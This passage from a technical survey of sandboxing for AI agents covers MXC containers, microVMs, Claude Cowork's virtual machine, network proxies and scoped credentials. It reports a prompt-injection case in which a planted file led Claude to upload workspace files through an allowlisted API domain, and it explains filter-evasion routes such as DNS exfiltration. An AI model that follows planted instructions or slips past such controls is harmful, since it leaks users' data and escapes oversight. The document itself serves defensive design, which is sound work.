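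The final design adds two accounts, two programs and a setup step that requires administrator rights. Developers without those rights may need help from their IT department to set it up. Wiesen gives no setup times, so it is hard to tell how much the delays matter in practice. His account does show that the kernel's access checks were adequate for limiting writes. Most of the added parts are needed because the firewall and those checks identify programs in different ways, which only Microsoft could change.

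### Microsoft's response

Microsoft had already tried to make AppContainer suit a wider range of software. In 2023 it released a preview of Win32 app isolation, which runs ordinary Windows desktop programs in an AppContainer. Developers declare the capabilities their app needs, and a profiling tool helps by recording what the app tries to use. This works well for a program like a photo editor, whose needs change mainly when its developer releases a new version, but an agent's needs can change with every command.

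Microsoft later took a different approach for its own Copilot agents, giving them a separate standard account and a workspace with its own desktop. The feature was experimental and off by default.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it dates the general release to 7 October. Developers build MXC into their own products using toolkits for Rust, .NET and Node.js. According to Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Logan Iyer said the principle is that an agent cannot be its own security authority. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may need to change the site's code and read the server's configuration, but those needs don't justify letting it change the configuration.

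The harness gives MXC a command to run and a policy written in JSON, a text format for structured data. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) examined the source code of the June preview and found that a policy can list folders as read-only, read-write or denied, set network rules, and restrict parts of the user interface such as the clipboard. For Dana's tests, the policy could make the project writable, make the compiler and installed libraries readable, and block the network. MXC translates the policy into the controls of the chosen container, runs the command and returns its output.

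The French technology site Clubic describes four kinds of container in the general release.

| Container | How it separates the agent | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Quick commands and code that a model has just written |
| Session | A separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in graphical applications |
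| WSL | A Linux container, run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Linux development tools on Windows |
| MicroVM (experimental) | A small virtual machine that relies on hardware support | Riskier tasks |

### How MXC adapts AppContainer

MXC makes AppContainer more flexible mainly by letting the harness supply a policy each time it runs a command. The developer of an ordinary AppContainer app declares its permissions while packaging it. With MXC, the harness can give the test runner one set of permissions and a package installer another. Holmwood, who read the code, describes roughly how this works.

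1. MXC registers an AppContainer under a chosen name, and Windows gives it a SID of its own.
2. MXC adds the capabilities listed in the policy. In one of its network settings, it also adds the `internetClient` capability if the policy allows internet access by default.
3. It gives the container access to the files and folders in the policy.
4. It creates the process in a suspended state, attaches the limits on the user interface, and only then lets it run. The process therefore never has a moment without those limits.

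OpenAI had to create extra accounts because Windows Firewall cannot match a rule to a SID on a restricted token's extra list. An AppContainer avoids this problem because the firewall can match a rule to its SID. A rule can therefore block the Python program that an agent started without blocking the one that Dana started, even though both run under her account from the same `python.exe`.

AppContainer also restricts reads, which a write-restricted token does not. An AppContainer starts with almost no access, so Dana's private key should be unreadable unless the policy includes it. MXC also builds a new set of environment variables for each process, so a command does not inherit an access token that exists only in the harness's variables. In Claude Code, the command would inherit that token by default.

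File access was the least settled part of the preview. The code contained three methods and chose the strongest one that the machine and the MXC build supported.

- The preferred method passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call, `CreateProcessInSandbox`, and Windows sets up the container. Microsoft published documentation for this call in May 2026, which Holmwood takes as a strong sign that the company intended it for the general release.
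- Another method registers the allowed paths with a Windows component that checks the container's file requests as they happen. This leaves the files' own ACLs unchanged, but the standard preview build left it out.
- The fallback edits the ACLs of the user's real files, much as Codex does. MXC must then record every change so that it can undo it later, even after a crash.

On machines that support only the fallback, MXC has some of the drawbacks that Wiesen described. The general release needs a recent version of Windows 11. According to IlSoftware.it, the minimum build on version 24H2 is 26100.9278 for process containers and 26100.9550 for session containers.

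These changes address only part of OpenAI's objection. The harness no longer needs one declaration covering everything an agent might ever do, but it still has to determine which files a given compiler or package manager will open. The command fails if the policy omits one of them, and allowing everything would give up the advantage of AppContainer.

### Finding out what a command needs

MXC can run a process container in three modes to help developers write these policies. According to Clubic, enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations but also records each refusal in a JSON report. Permissive mode records these operations but lets them go ahead, although the system's other protections still apply. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

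Suppose the developers of Dana's agent forget that her compiler reads a settings file in her profile folder. In learning mode, the compiler fails and the report shows which file it tried to read. If the compiler stops at the first blocked file, the developers may have to repeat this several times before the whole build works. One run in permissive mode could show everything the build needs, but MXC's limits would not protect Dana's laptop during that run, so permissive mode is safest with a trusted project on a test machine.

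In either mode, a report lists what a command tried to use, which may include things it shouldn't have access to. If a malicious package reads Dana's private key during a permissive run, the report lists the key along with the compiler's settings, so someone has to decide which entries belong in the policy. A report from one run may also miss files that the compiler needs only occasionally, and an agent that picks different commands next time will need different files.

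### Containers with their own account or system

Microsoft says process containers may be too limiting for agents that work for hours or operate graphical applications, and recommends session containers for them instead. In the preview that Holmwood studied, Windows created a new account for the agent and removed it afterwards. Because the agent had a different SID from the user, Windows by default denied it access to the user's profile folder, personal settings and encrypted secrets. MXC then shared only the folders that the harness requested. The idea is the same as OpenAI's two accounts, but the operating system manages the account, and MXC doesn't automatically give it access to the user's profile.

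Sharing a folder also shared everything inside it, so a harness that asked to share the C: drive would give the agent's account access to the whole drive. The preview contained an emergency filter that silently dropped requests to share entire drives, the Windows folder and a few similar locations. According to comments in the code, some alternative path spellings and links could get past the filter, and Windows itself needed a proper fix.

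The WSL containers run Linux tools inside a lightweight virtual machine, with selected Windows folders available as read-only or writable. Microsoft's *WSL container is now available for public preview* (2026) announced the feature they depend on at the end of June. One of the experimental microVM designs instead gives the agent copies of folders. It copies the writable files back when the program exits normally, but not after a crash or a timeout. A command that hangs therefore cannot leave half-finished changes in Dana's project, but she also loses any useful work it had done.

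### One policy, different strengths

The same JSON policy can give different protection on different systems, so a developer who tests it on one cannot assume that it holds on another. In the June code, this was true of a policy that allowed only one documentation site. On Windows, MXC could create firewall rules for the container. On macOS, Holmwood found that a list of allowed sites became permission to reach any site, because Seatbelt cannot filter connections by website name. On Linux, MXC by default applied such a list through a proxy, which programs could bypass by connecting directly. OpenAI's first network design had the same weakness. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the preview, reports that denied paths did not yet work on Windows.

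The preview's documentation warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and the notes add that the default policies were overly permissive. These warnings predate the October release, and Microsoft may have fixed the problems since. General availability means Microsoft considers MXC ready for use in products, but it does not by itself show that Microsoft has fixed every problem.

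### Controls still to come

MXC protects Windows 11 users only if a product's developer has integrated it, and only for the work that the product runs inside a container. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and the open-source agent OpenClaw already support MXC, whose lightest Windows containers rely on AppContainer. Clubic lists Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity among the products due to follow. Users may also have to turn MXC on. In the GitHub Copilot app, for example, they select an option to sandbox new sessions of a project.

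Several controls for companies are also unfinished. Administrators will be able to use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, to set their own limits on process containers, whatever permissions an agent's developer has chosen. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft promises these policies "soon". *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (Exame, 2026) says that identity controls are also due later, and will use Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. Agent 365, a service for monitoring agents, will let a security team restrict a compromised agent while the employee keeps working. Until the Intune policies arrive, companies that want to limit process containers largely depend on the policy or settings each agent's developer provides.

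## Giving the agent a separate machine

Most sandboxes described so far start with the user's own computer and take access away, so whoever writes the policy has to think of everything that needs protecting. Codex, for example, leaves Dana's private key readable by default. With a separate machine, the user's operating system stays as it is, and the agent runs in a second system that starts with none of the user's files. The user then shares only what the task needs. A mistake usually leaves the agent without a file it needs, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

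A separate machine can also protect against flaws in the kernel. Commands under bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt make their system calls to the same kernel that enforces the policy, so a serious flaw in that kernel can defeat even a strict policy. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) examines seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape from containers. One of them, Dirty Pipe, let an ordinary user write to cached file data that should have been read-only. If the agent's machine has its own kernel, an attacker who exploits such a flaw gains control of that machine but not of the user's.

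The agent can then work with fewer interruptions, because installing a package or changing a system setting affects only its own machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this as the company's reason for offering Claude Code with a ready-made container in which the agent can run unattended.

### What each kind of machine separates

The host isolates a container and its packaged files from other programs using namespaces, resource limits and seccomp filters, largely the same features that bubblewrap-based sandboxes use. Every system call still goes to the host's kernel, so a container can keep Dana's files out of the agent's reach but doesn't protect her from flaws in that kernel.

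gVisor puts another layer in between. When a command in a gVisor container calls `open()`, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it in Sentry, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some of its work, but the agent's commands no longer call that kernel directly.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles its programs' system calls. A hypervisor, usually with help from the processor, keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. Another program, the virtual machine monitor, supplies virtual disks and network cards. A full virtual machine imitates a general-purpose computer, often including its start-up firmware, so it can run almost any operating system. A microVM leaves out most of the imitated hardware and firmware. Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, provides only a few virtual devices. Kata Containers runs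 each ordinary container inside a lightweight virtual machine.

| | What handles the agent's system calls | What must work correctly to protect the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the container software |
| gVisor | Sentry, with some help from the host's kernel | Sentry and the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | The hypervisor and a small monitor |
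| Full virtual machine | The virtual machine's own kernel | The hypervisor and a larger monitor |

*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) shows the difference by running one memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and starting another beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. Ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down as the programs competed for the same lock in the host's kernel. Firecracker did not, because each microVM's kernel managed memory that the host had already allocated to it. The test measured speed, not resistance to attack, but it shows that gVisor still depends on a shared kernel.

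Writers disagree about how much of the host's kernel a microVM removes from the trusted computing base. Prasakis (2026) argues in *SideKernel* that the agent cannot reach the host's kernel at all and would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor. Moore and Zenla point out that KVM, the hypervisor Firecracker uses, is itself part of the Linux kernel, and that researchers have attacked the host's kernel through operations that Kata and Firecracker forward to it. Moore and Zenla favour Xen, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, and their company sells a product based on it. All three agree that an agent in a microVM cannot make ordinary system calls to the host, which leaves an attacker far fewer ways to attack the host.

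### The cost of starting and running one

Two groups have published start-up times for several of these methods, which they compared with their own systems. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, started a small web server 1,000 times on a 20-core Intel server and measured how long the first reply took. Moore and Zenla measured how long a container took to start on an eight-core machine that already had the container's files, and averaged five runs.

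| | First reply, Segarra and colleagues (median) | Container start, Moore and Zenla (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | not tested |
| Docker container | not tested | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | not tested | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | not tested |

The columns differ because they show times for different things. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but a usable sandbox also needs a network connection and a running application. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's memory, avoids most of this work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured a slower boot of about 6.5 seconds for a conventional virtual machine with firmware and a full Linux system.

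Even a 6.5-second startup matters little if one machine lasts for a whole session, but it matters much more if the harness starts a new machine for every command. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

Slowdown after start-up depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. This barely affected response times, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. The slowdown matters more when the agent builds software. When Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, it took at least one and a half times as long under either gVisor or Kata as under Docker. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on details of system calls that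 gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly, so the tests of a project like Dana's could run slowly or fail.

Virtual machines also need more memory. In Segarra and colleagues' tests, a web server in a microVM running Linux used about ten times as much memory as one in their own stripped-down virtual machine. This limits how many sandboxes fit on a cloud provider's server, and it affects laptops too.

Installing what the agent needs can take longer than starting its machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a container with three Python packages that the host had not yet downloaded took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15 of those seconds. Preparing everything in advance is difficult because agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions.

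A snapshot containing every popular package would avoid the downloads but load slowly. Sivaraman and colleagues found that restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 3 milliseconds for each megabyte of memory. Their system therefore keeps several small snapshots and chooses the one that takes the least total time to restore and then import whatever is missing. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes for agents, puts idle ones to sleep. In April 2026 it announced snapshots so that an agent could resume work without downloading its project and packages again.

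### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic announced in January 2026, is an agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The first version ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, files and processes. The only user files in the virtual machine were those in a workspace folder the user had chosen and in the `.claude` folder.

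Anthropic offers three ways to share, or mount, a folder.

- Read-only lets the agent open files but not change them.
- Read-write also lets it create, change and delete them.
- Read-write-no-delete lets it create and change files but not delete them. The agent can presumably still overwrite a file's contents, which may be just as bad.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, an encrypted store for passwords and similar secrets, so a hijacked agent cannot steal them from inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine instead receives a token that has narrower rights and lasts for one session. Revoking the token does not affect the user's own login.

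In this first version of Cowork, the agent loop, the core of the harness, also ran inside the virtual machine. Claude Code's loop runs outside its sandbox and can run a command without the sandbox, for example after a user approves it too hastily. Cowork had no program outside the virtual machine that could make such an exception.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found few defences within the virtual machine. A background program had full administrator rights, and there were no firewall rules. Anthropic says it deliberately kept the inner defences minimal. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of the machine.

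### What moved back to the host

Anthropic soon found that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Claude could not explain the error because the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could keep responding and help fix the problem.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which run on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and updates to the machine could break the software they relied on. Some could never have run inside it because they had to communicate with other programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators can turn them off.

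Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the result for sessions that still run on the user's computer.

| | Original design | Current local sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and code that Claude writes | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host |
| Built-in tools that read and write files or fetch web pages | Virtual machine | Host, under the application's own permission checks |
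| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | Host |

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach. That is fair for the code, but not for the built-in file tools. A request for a file outside the workspace used to fail because the virtual machine did not contain that file. The file does exist on the host, so the application has to refuse the request. Anthropic warns that such checks can go wrong with symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. If software approves a path before following the links in it, a link in an approved folder can lead outside that folder. Anthropic also says that the custom software around its sandboxes has failed more often than established components such as hypervisors, which is a reason to worry about replacing a limit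 enforced by a hypervisor with one enforced by an application.

The change to MCP servers probably matters more, because nothing in the virtual machine limits them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that the commands that start these servers often run outside the sandbox and give attackers a way around it, and recommends sandboxing them too.

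When Cowork's virtual machine fails, shell commands stop with the message "workspace unavailable", but the file and web tools keep working. Claude Code, by contrast, runs commands unprotected when its sandbox is missing.

Isolation also hides the agent's actions from a company's security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. EDR software can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and cannot inspect the commands run inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. EDR software should be able to monitor the parts of Cowork that moved to the host, which partly compensates for their weaker isolation.

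### From the laptop to the cloud

Running the virtual machine locally was unpopular. Pluto Security found that it used four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) quotes Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, as saying that users disliked its effect on disk space, battery life and performance, and disliked that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

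Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Each session gets its own temporary sandbox. When Claude needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app sends a copy of only that file, provided the app is open and the user has connected the folder. This exposes less to the agent's code than a mounted folder does, but the file leaves the user's computer, and a program on the host again decides what to share.

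Clubic's *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* reports that companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can still choose to run tasks locally for now. Anthropic directs individuals to Claude Code if they want new tasks to run only on their own computers, so they get an operating-system sandbox instead of a virtual machine.

### Shared folders and missing tools

A virtual machine has a strong boundary, but the agent inside can still reach whatever the user shares with it. Prasakis, whose SideKernel runs coding agents in microVMs on Macs, warns that an agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted folder. If Dana's project contains a file of passwords, mounting the project exposes them to the agent. The attack in OpenAI's example, which uses an altered code formatter, would also work here, because Dana's editor would run the formatter on the host.

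Developers also have to recreate their working environment. Scripps AI Enablement's user guide *Claude Cowork* notes that command-line tools installed only on the user's computer do not run in Cowork's virtual machine. Some tools can't be moved to a Linux virtual machine at all, such as Xcode, which developers need to build iPhone apps.

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers reached through his professional network and university, and treats the results as informal. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight reported trouble with ports and local networking, eight with setting up tools and logins again, and seven with sharing files. But 60 percent of those who did not use a sandbox had never considered one, so inconvenience explains only part of the low use.

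SideKernel reduces this inconvenience by adding connections to the host. For instance, if the agent starts a web server in the microVM, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. A developer can then test a web application as usual, but a malicious agent could use the same connection to offer a harmful service to the host.

Users can avoid much of the exposure by giving the agent a copy of the project instead of mounting the real folder. If the copy is a Git clone, Dana later fetches only the changes the agent has committed. An altered formatter in a folder that Git ignores would stay in the clone, as would any hooks the agent had added. She still has to review the committed code before running it. She can also use an operating-system sandbox inside the virtual machine to protect particular files. NVIDIA's guidance supports this combination, since it recommends a separate kernel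 but requires limits on network destinations and file writes.

For the example task, Dana could start a microVM, clone the project into it and install the compiler, the test runner and the library. The first setup might take longer than the repair, but a snapshot would make later sessions faster. The agent could then edit files, run the tests and record a commit without access to her private key, mail or other projects, which would not be in the microVM. Its access to files and programs would be closer to what the task requires than under Codex's default. The microVM does not narrow network access unless she adds a rule, because an ordinary connection can reach any site, not just the library's documentation. Opening the pull request requires a credential from outside the microVM. Dana could fetch the commit and push it herself, or give the agent a token, but the hypervisor cannot restrict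 that token to one branch.

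## Limiting network access and credentials

A virtual machine can't restrict what an agent does with a token, so people who hold the third view would put permissions where the agent's actions reach other systems. They use egress controls, which limit where a program may send network traffic, and credentials that let the agent do only part of what its user may do.

The harness can also check tool calls before anything reaches the network. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock recommends using both this check and network rules because they fail in different ways. A request that a harness bug lets through still has to pass the network rules. They also cover child processes, such as a test that opens its own connection without using the harness's tools. Cloudflare, which sells such network controls, published Silverlock's design on its blog, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

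### What a network check can examine

A web request passes through several layers of software before it leaves a computer. A check at a lower layer has less information about what the request is for.

| Where the check happens | What it can examine | A rule it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The server's numeric address and the port | Allow port 443 at a list of addresses |
| Domain name | The name that the program looks up or gives when it connects | Allow `github.com` |
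| Encrypted connection | The timing and amount of data in each direction | Close a connection after it has sent 10 MB |
| HTTP request, after decryption | The method, path, headers and body | Allow downloads from one repository |
| The service's own operation | The account, its permissions and the thing it wants to change | Accept a push to one branch |

Domain names identify websites better than IP addresses do, because thousands of unrelated sites can share one hosting company's servers, and a large site's addresses change often. A program normally looks up a site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get its address, then sends the name again at the start of the encrypted connection so that the server can present the right certificate. A network filter can usually read the name both times.

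A program can sometimes evade a filter that checks only the site name given at connection, because the program chooses that name. On some shared hosting networks, it can name an approved site when it connects and then request a different one once the connection is encrypted. An egress control is also incomplete if it leaves DNS lookups open, because they can leak data. If a program looks up a name made of a stolen password followed by an attacker's domain, the attacker's DNS server may receive the password as part of the query.

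### Reading a repository without uploading to it

Suppose Dana wants her agent to download from one GitHub repository but never upload to it. Git, the version-control program, uses the same domain and port for both, so no address or domain rule can allow downloads while blocking uploads.

The difference between a Git download and upload appears only in the HTTP request. To download, Git sends a GET request for a list of branches, then a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`. To upload, it sends a similar GET request, then a POST request to a path ending in `git-receive-pack`. (The names describe what the server does, so `git-upload-pack` is the download.) A proxy that can read the path could allow downloads and refuse uploads.

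Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that allows only requests that use GET, HTTP's method for fetching data. This simpler rule would block Git downloads, which use POST, and it wouldn't reliably prevent uploads, since a program can put a secret in the URL it requests.

Limiting uploads to one branch takes more work. Git lists the branches to be changed at the start of the upload's body, so the proxy has to understand Git's format. GitHub's GraphQL interface is even harder to restrict, because it accepts both reads and changes as POST requests to a single path, so the proxy has to interpret each query. Every such rule adds service-specific code to the trusted computing base, and somebody has to update that code when the service changes.

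### A proxy outside the sandbox

A proxy receives a program's requests and forwards the ones it allows. It limits the program's network access only if the program has no other way out. OpenAI's first network design for Windows left programs another way out. A sandbox can remove every other route, for example with a Linux network namespace whose only exit leads to the proxy.

An ordinary proxy handles an encrypted connection without decrypting it.

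1. Git asks the proxy to connect it to `github.com` on port 443.
2. The proxy compares that name with its list. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address itself and connects, so the agent needs no DNS access of its own.
3. Git and GitHub set up encryption through the proxy, which copies the encrypted data in both directions.

To enforce a rule about paths or branches, the proxy has to change the third step. It presents Git with its own certificate for `github.com`, decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to GitHub over another encrypted connection.

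Cloudflare's proxies for rented sandboxes can limit an agent's network access. They run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it, and their owner writes the rules as short programs. A rule can depend on which sandbox sent the request, and it can change during a task. For example, the proxy can let the agent install packages from GitHub and the npm package registry at the start, then block all traffic. Cloudflare calls the added delay "extremely minimal" but gives no measurements.

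According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices in October 2026. These include strict network allowlists, which permit only named destinations, enforced through a monitored gateway. The three US agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and advise them to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes.

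### What decryption costs

The main drawback of decryption is that it can break programs inside the sandbox. These programs have to trust the certificates that the proxy creates, but many programming languages and tools keep their own lists of trusted issuers, so each may need separate configuration before it can connect. Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their own service, a practice called pinning, and will refuse the proxy's. Connections in which the program identifies itself with its own certificate also fail unless the proxy holds that certificate and its private key.

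The proxy also becomes a valuable target. It handles passwords, private messages and source code unencrypted, and an attacker who stole its certificate-signing key could impersonate any website to the sandbox. If the proxy doesn't verify the real server's certificate, the program loses a protection it had before.

Engineers can limit these drawbacks by decrypting only the traffic that needs a detailed rule. Dana's proxy might decrypt connections to GitHub but forward those to the documentation site without decrypting them. The documentation site poses less risk because the agent has no account there, although the agent could still leak data in the URLs it requests.

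### Keeping the real key away from the agent

Many programs receive an access token through an environment variable or a file. Cloudflare calls this arguably the simplest method and the least secure, because the owner has to trust that nothing in the sandbox will leak the token.

A proxy that can alter requests offers an alternative, credential substitution. In the sandboxing tool Nono, it works as follows.

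1. The tool receives a placeholder, which Nono calls a phantom credential.
2. The tool sends its request with the placeholder where the real key would go.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager.
4. The proxy adds the key to the request, but only if the request is going to the approved service.

An attacker who steals the placeholder gets nothing useful, since no online service accepts it. Help Net Security quotes Nono's creator, Luke Hinds, describing the last two steps. Cloudflare's proxies can likewise add a different key for each sandbox.

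The method is harder to apply when a program calculates something from its key instead of sending the key. Requests to Amazon's cloud services, for example, carry a signature calculated from the secret key. A signature made with a placeholder would be wrong, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key.

Credential substitution prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. While the proxy adds Dana's key to requests, the agent can do anything at that service that the key and the proxy's rules allow. SSH has had the same weakness for decades. A program called `ssh-agent`, which is unrelated to AI, can hold a user's private key and answer login challenges for other programs. Those programs never read the key, but any program that can contact `ssh-agent` can log in as the key's owner.

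### When an approved domain received stolen files

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report that Claude Cowork's allowlist could let files reach an attacker. Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to use the model, so its proxy allowed that domain.

1. The user's workspace contained a malicious file, which carried hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the workspace.
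3. It called Anthropic's Files API, a service for storing files, and used the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found `api.anthropic.com` on its list and let the request through.
5. Anthropic's service stored the files in the attacker's account.

Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Credential substitution alone would not have helped either, because the attacker had supplied a key and the agent did not need to steal the user's.

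Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something, since the fetch would start outside the virtual machine and bypass its network rules. The check runs inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

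An agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine could probably tamper with a proxy running there. A proxy on the host could apply the same rule more safely, but Anthropic's post does not compare the two locations.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter. Approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. For instance, the npm registry uses the same domain for downloading and publishing packages. An agent allowed to install packages could publish Dana's source code as a new package if it read planted text containing an attacker's token.

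The same fix would help there, since a proxy could remove any credential it had not added. It would help less on GitHub, because Dana's account can post publicly. With her token, a hijacked agent could paste a secret into a comment on a stranger's project, and the proxy would find the correct token on the request. To prevent this, the service or the proxy must also limit what the token can do.

### OAuth scopes and delegation

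OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to an online account without giving it the password. The program, called the client, sends the user to the service's authorization server with a list of the scopes it requests. A scope is a label, such as `files:read`, for a set of operations on the service. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token with those scopes. The client attaches the token to each request, and the service refuses operations outside the token's scopes.

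The service itself enforces the limits on a scoped credential, so a proxy doesn't have to interpret encrypted requests. The service can identify which file or branch a request concerns and check who may change it. The limits also hold if the agent bypasses the proxy. But they are only as precise as the scopes that the service's developers chose, often years before anyone used agents.

The example task needs access to only one branch of one repository, but an application that uses GitHub's OAuth scopes has to request `repo` to push code to a private repository. That scope covers reading and writing in every repository Dana can access, public or private, unless an organization has restricted the application.

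GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which Dana can restrict to a single repository, with separate permissions for changing its contents and for pull requests. This is a large improvement, but permission to change the contents still covers every branch and also lets the agent merge its own pull request. Rules on the repository can protect the main branch, but they generally depend on who is acting. If Dana can push to that branch and the agent uses her token, the agent can push to it too. Giving the agent its own GitHub account or application avoids this.

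Older protocols may have no scopes. IMAP, which mail programs have used since the 1980s to read messages on a server, lets a logged-in program read, move or delete anything in the mailbox. Google added OAuth to its IMAP service, but a client must request the scope for full access to the account's mail, including permanent deletion. Gmail's newer interface has a read-only scope, which programs that support only IMAP can't use. For services with poor permissions, Cloudflare recommends writing the missing rules in a proxy. An IMAP proxy could pass on commands that read messages and block those that delete them.

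### More detailed requests and narrower tokens

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published Rich Authorization Requests as RFC 9396 in May 2023. The standard replaces or supplements scope labels with structured descriptions. Its leading example is a payment of a particular sum to a named merchant. If GitHub supported a suitable type of request, a description of Dana's task might look like this:

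```json
{
  "type": "repository_change",
  "identifier": "dana/parser",
  "actions": ["push", "open_pull_request"],
  "branch": "fix-failing-test"
}
```

The Rich Authorization Requests standard defines the general fields `type`, `identifier` and `actions`. The service has to define and enforce each type, any extra fields such as `branch`, and the values it accepts. A client can therefore use the standard to request a token limited to one branch, but the standard does not require the service to issue one. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST, in an August 2026 blog post, listed Rich Authorization Requests among the mechanisms that could give agents detailed permissions.

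Token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. A company's agent service might hold a token with broad access and, at the start of each task, exchange it for one that has fewer scopes and works at only one service. The authorization server controls what is issued. As with Rich Authorization Requests, narrowing a permission is useful only if the service receiving the token can check the restriction.

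Token exchange can also record delegation. If the agent uses a copy of Dana's token, the service's logs show only Dana. An exchanged token can name Dana as the person represented and, in a field called `act`, the agent as the current actor. When one agent passes work to another, earlier actors can stay in the token as a nested list. Under the standard, they are only a record for auditors, and services must not use them to decide on access.

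Most access tokens work for whoever holds them. DPoP, a standard from September 2023, ties a token to a secret key, and with every request the client must prove that it has the key. In Silverlock's design, the harness keeps this key and never gives it to the model, so a leaked token is useless by itself. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body or query parameters. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the entire request before checking it, then send it unchanged.

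### Authorization in MCP

MCP uses OAuth for servers that an agent reaches over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the 28 July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional. Web-based servers that support authorization should follow the specification, while local servers that exchange text directly with the harness should take their credentials from the environment. As a result, many local servers' tokens are in the environment variables that a sandbox has to clean up.

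For a web-based server, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The harness finds the server's authorization server and opens a browser, where the user approves the access.
3. The harness receives a token issued for that one MCP server.
4. The server checks that the token was meant for it before accepting a request.
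5. If a later request needs more access, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The harness can then ask for a new token.

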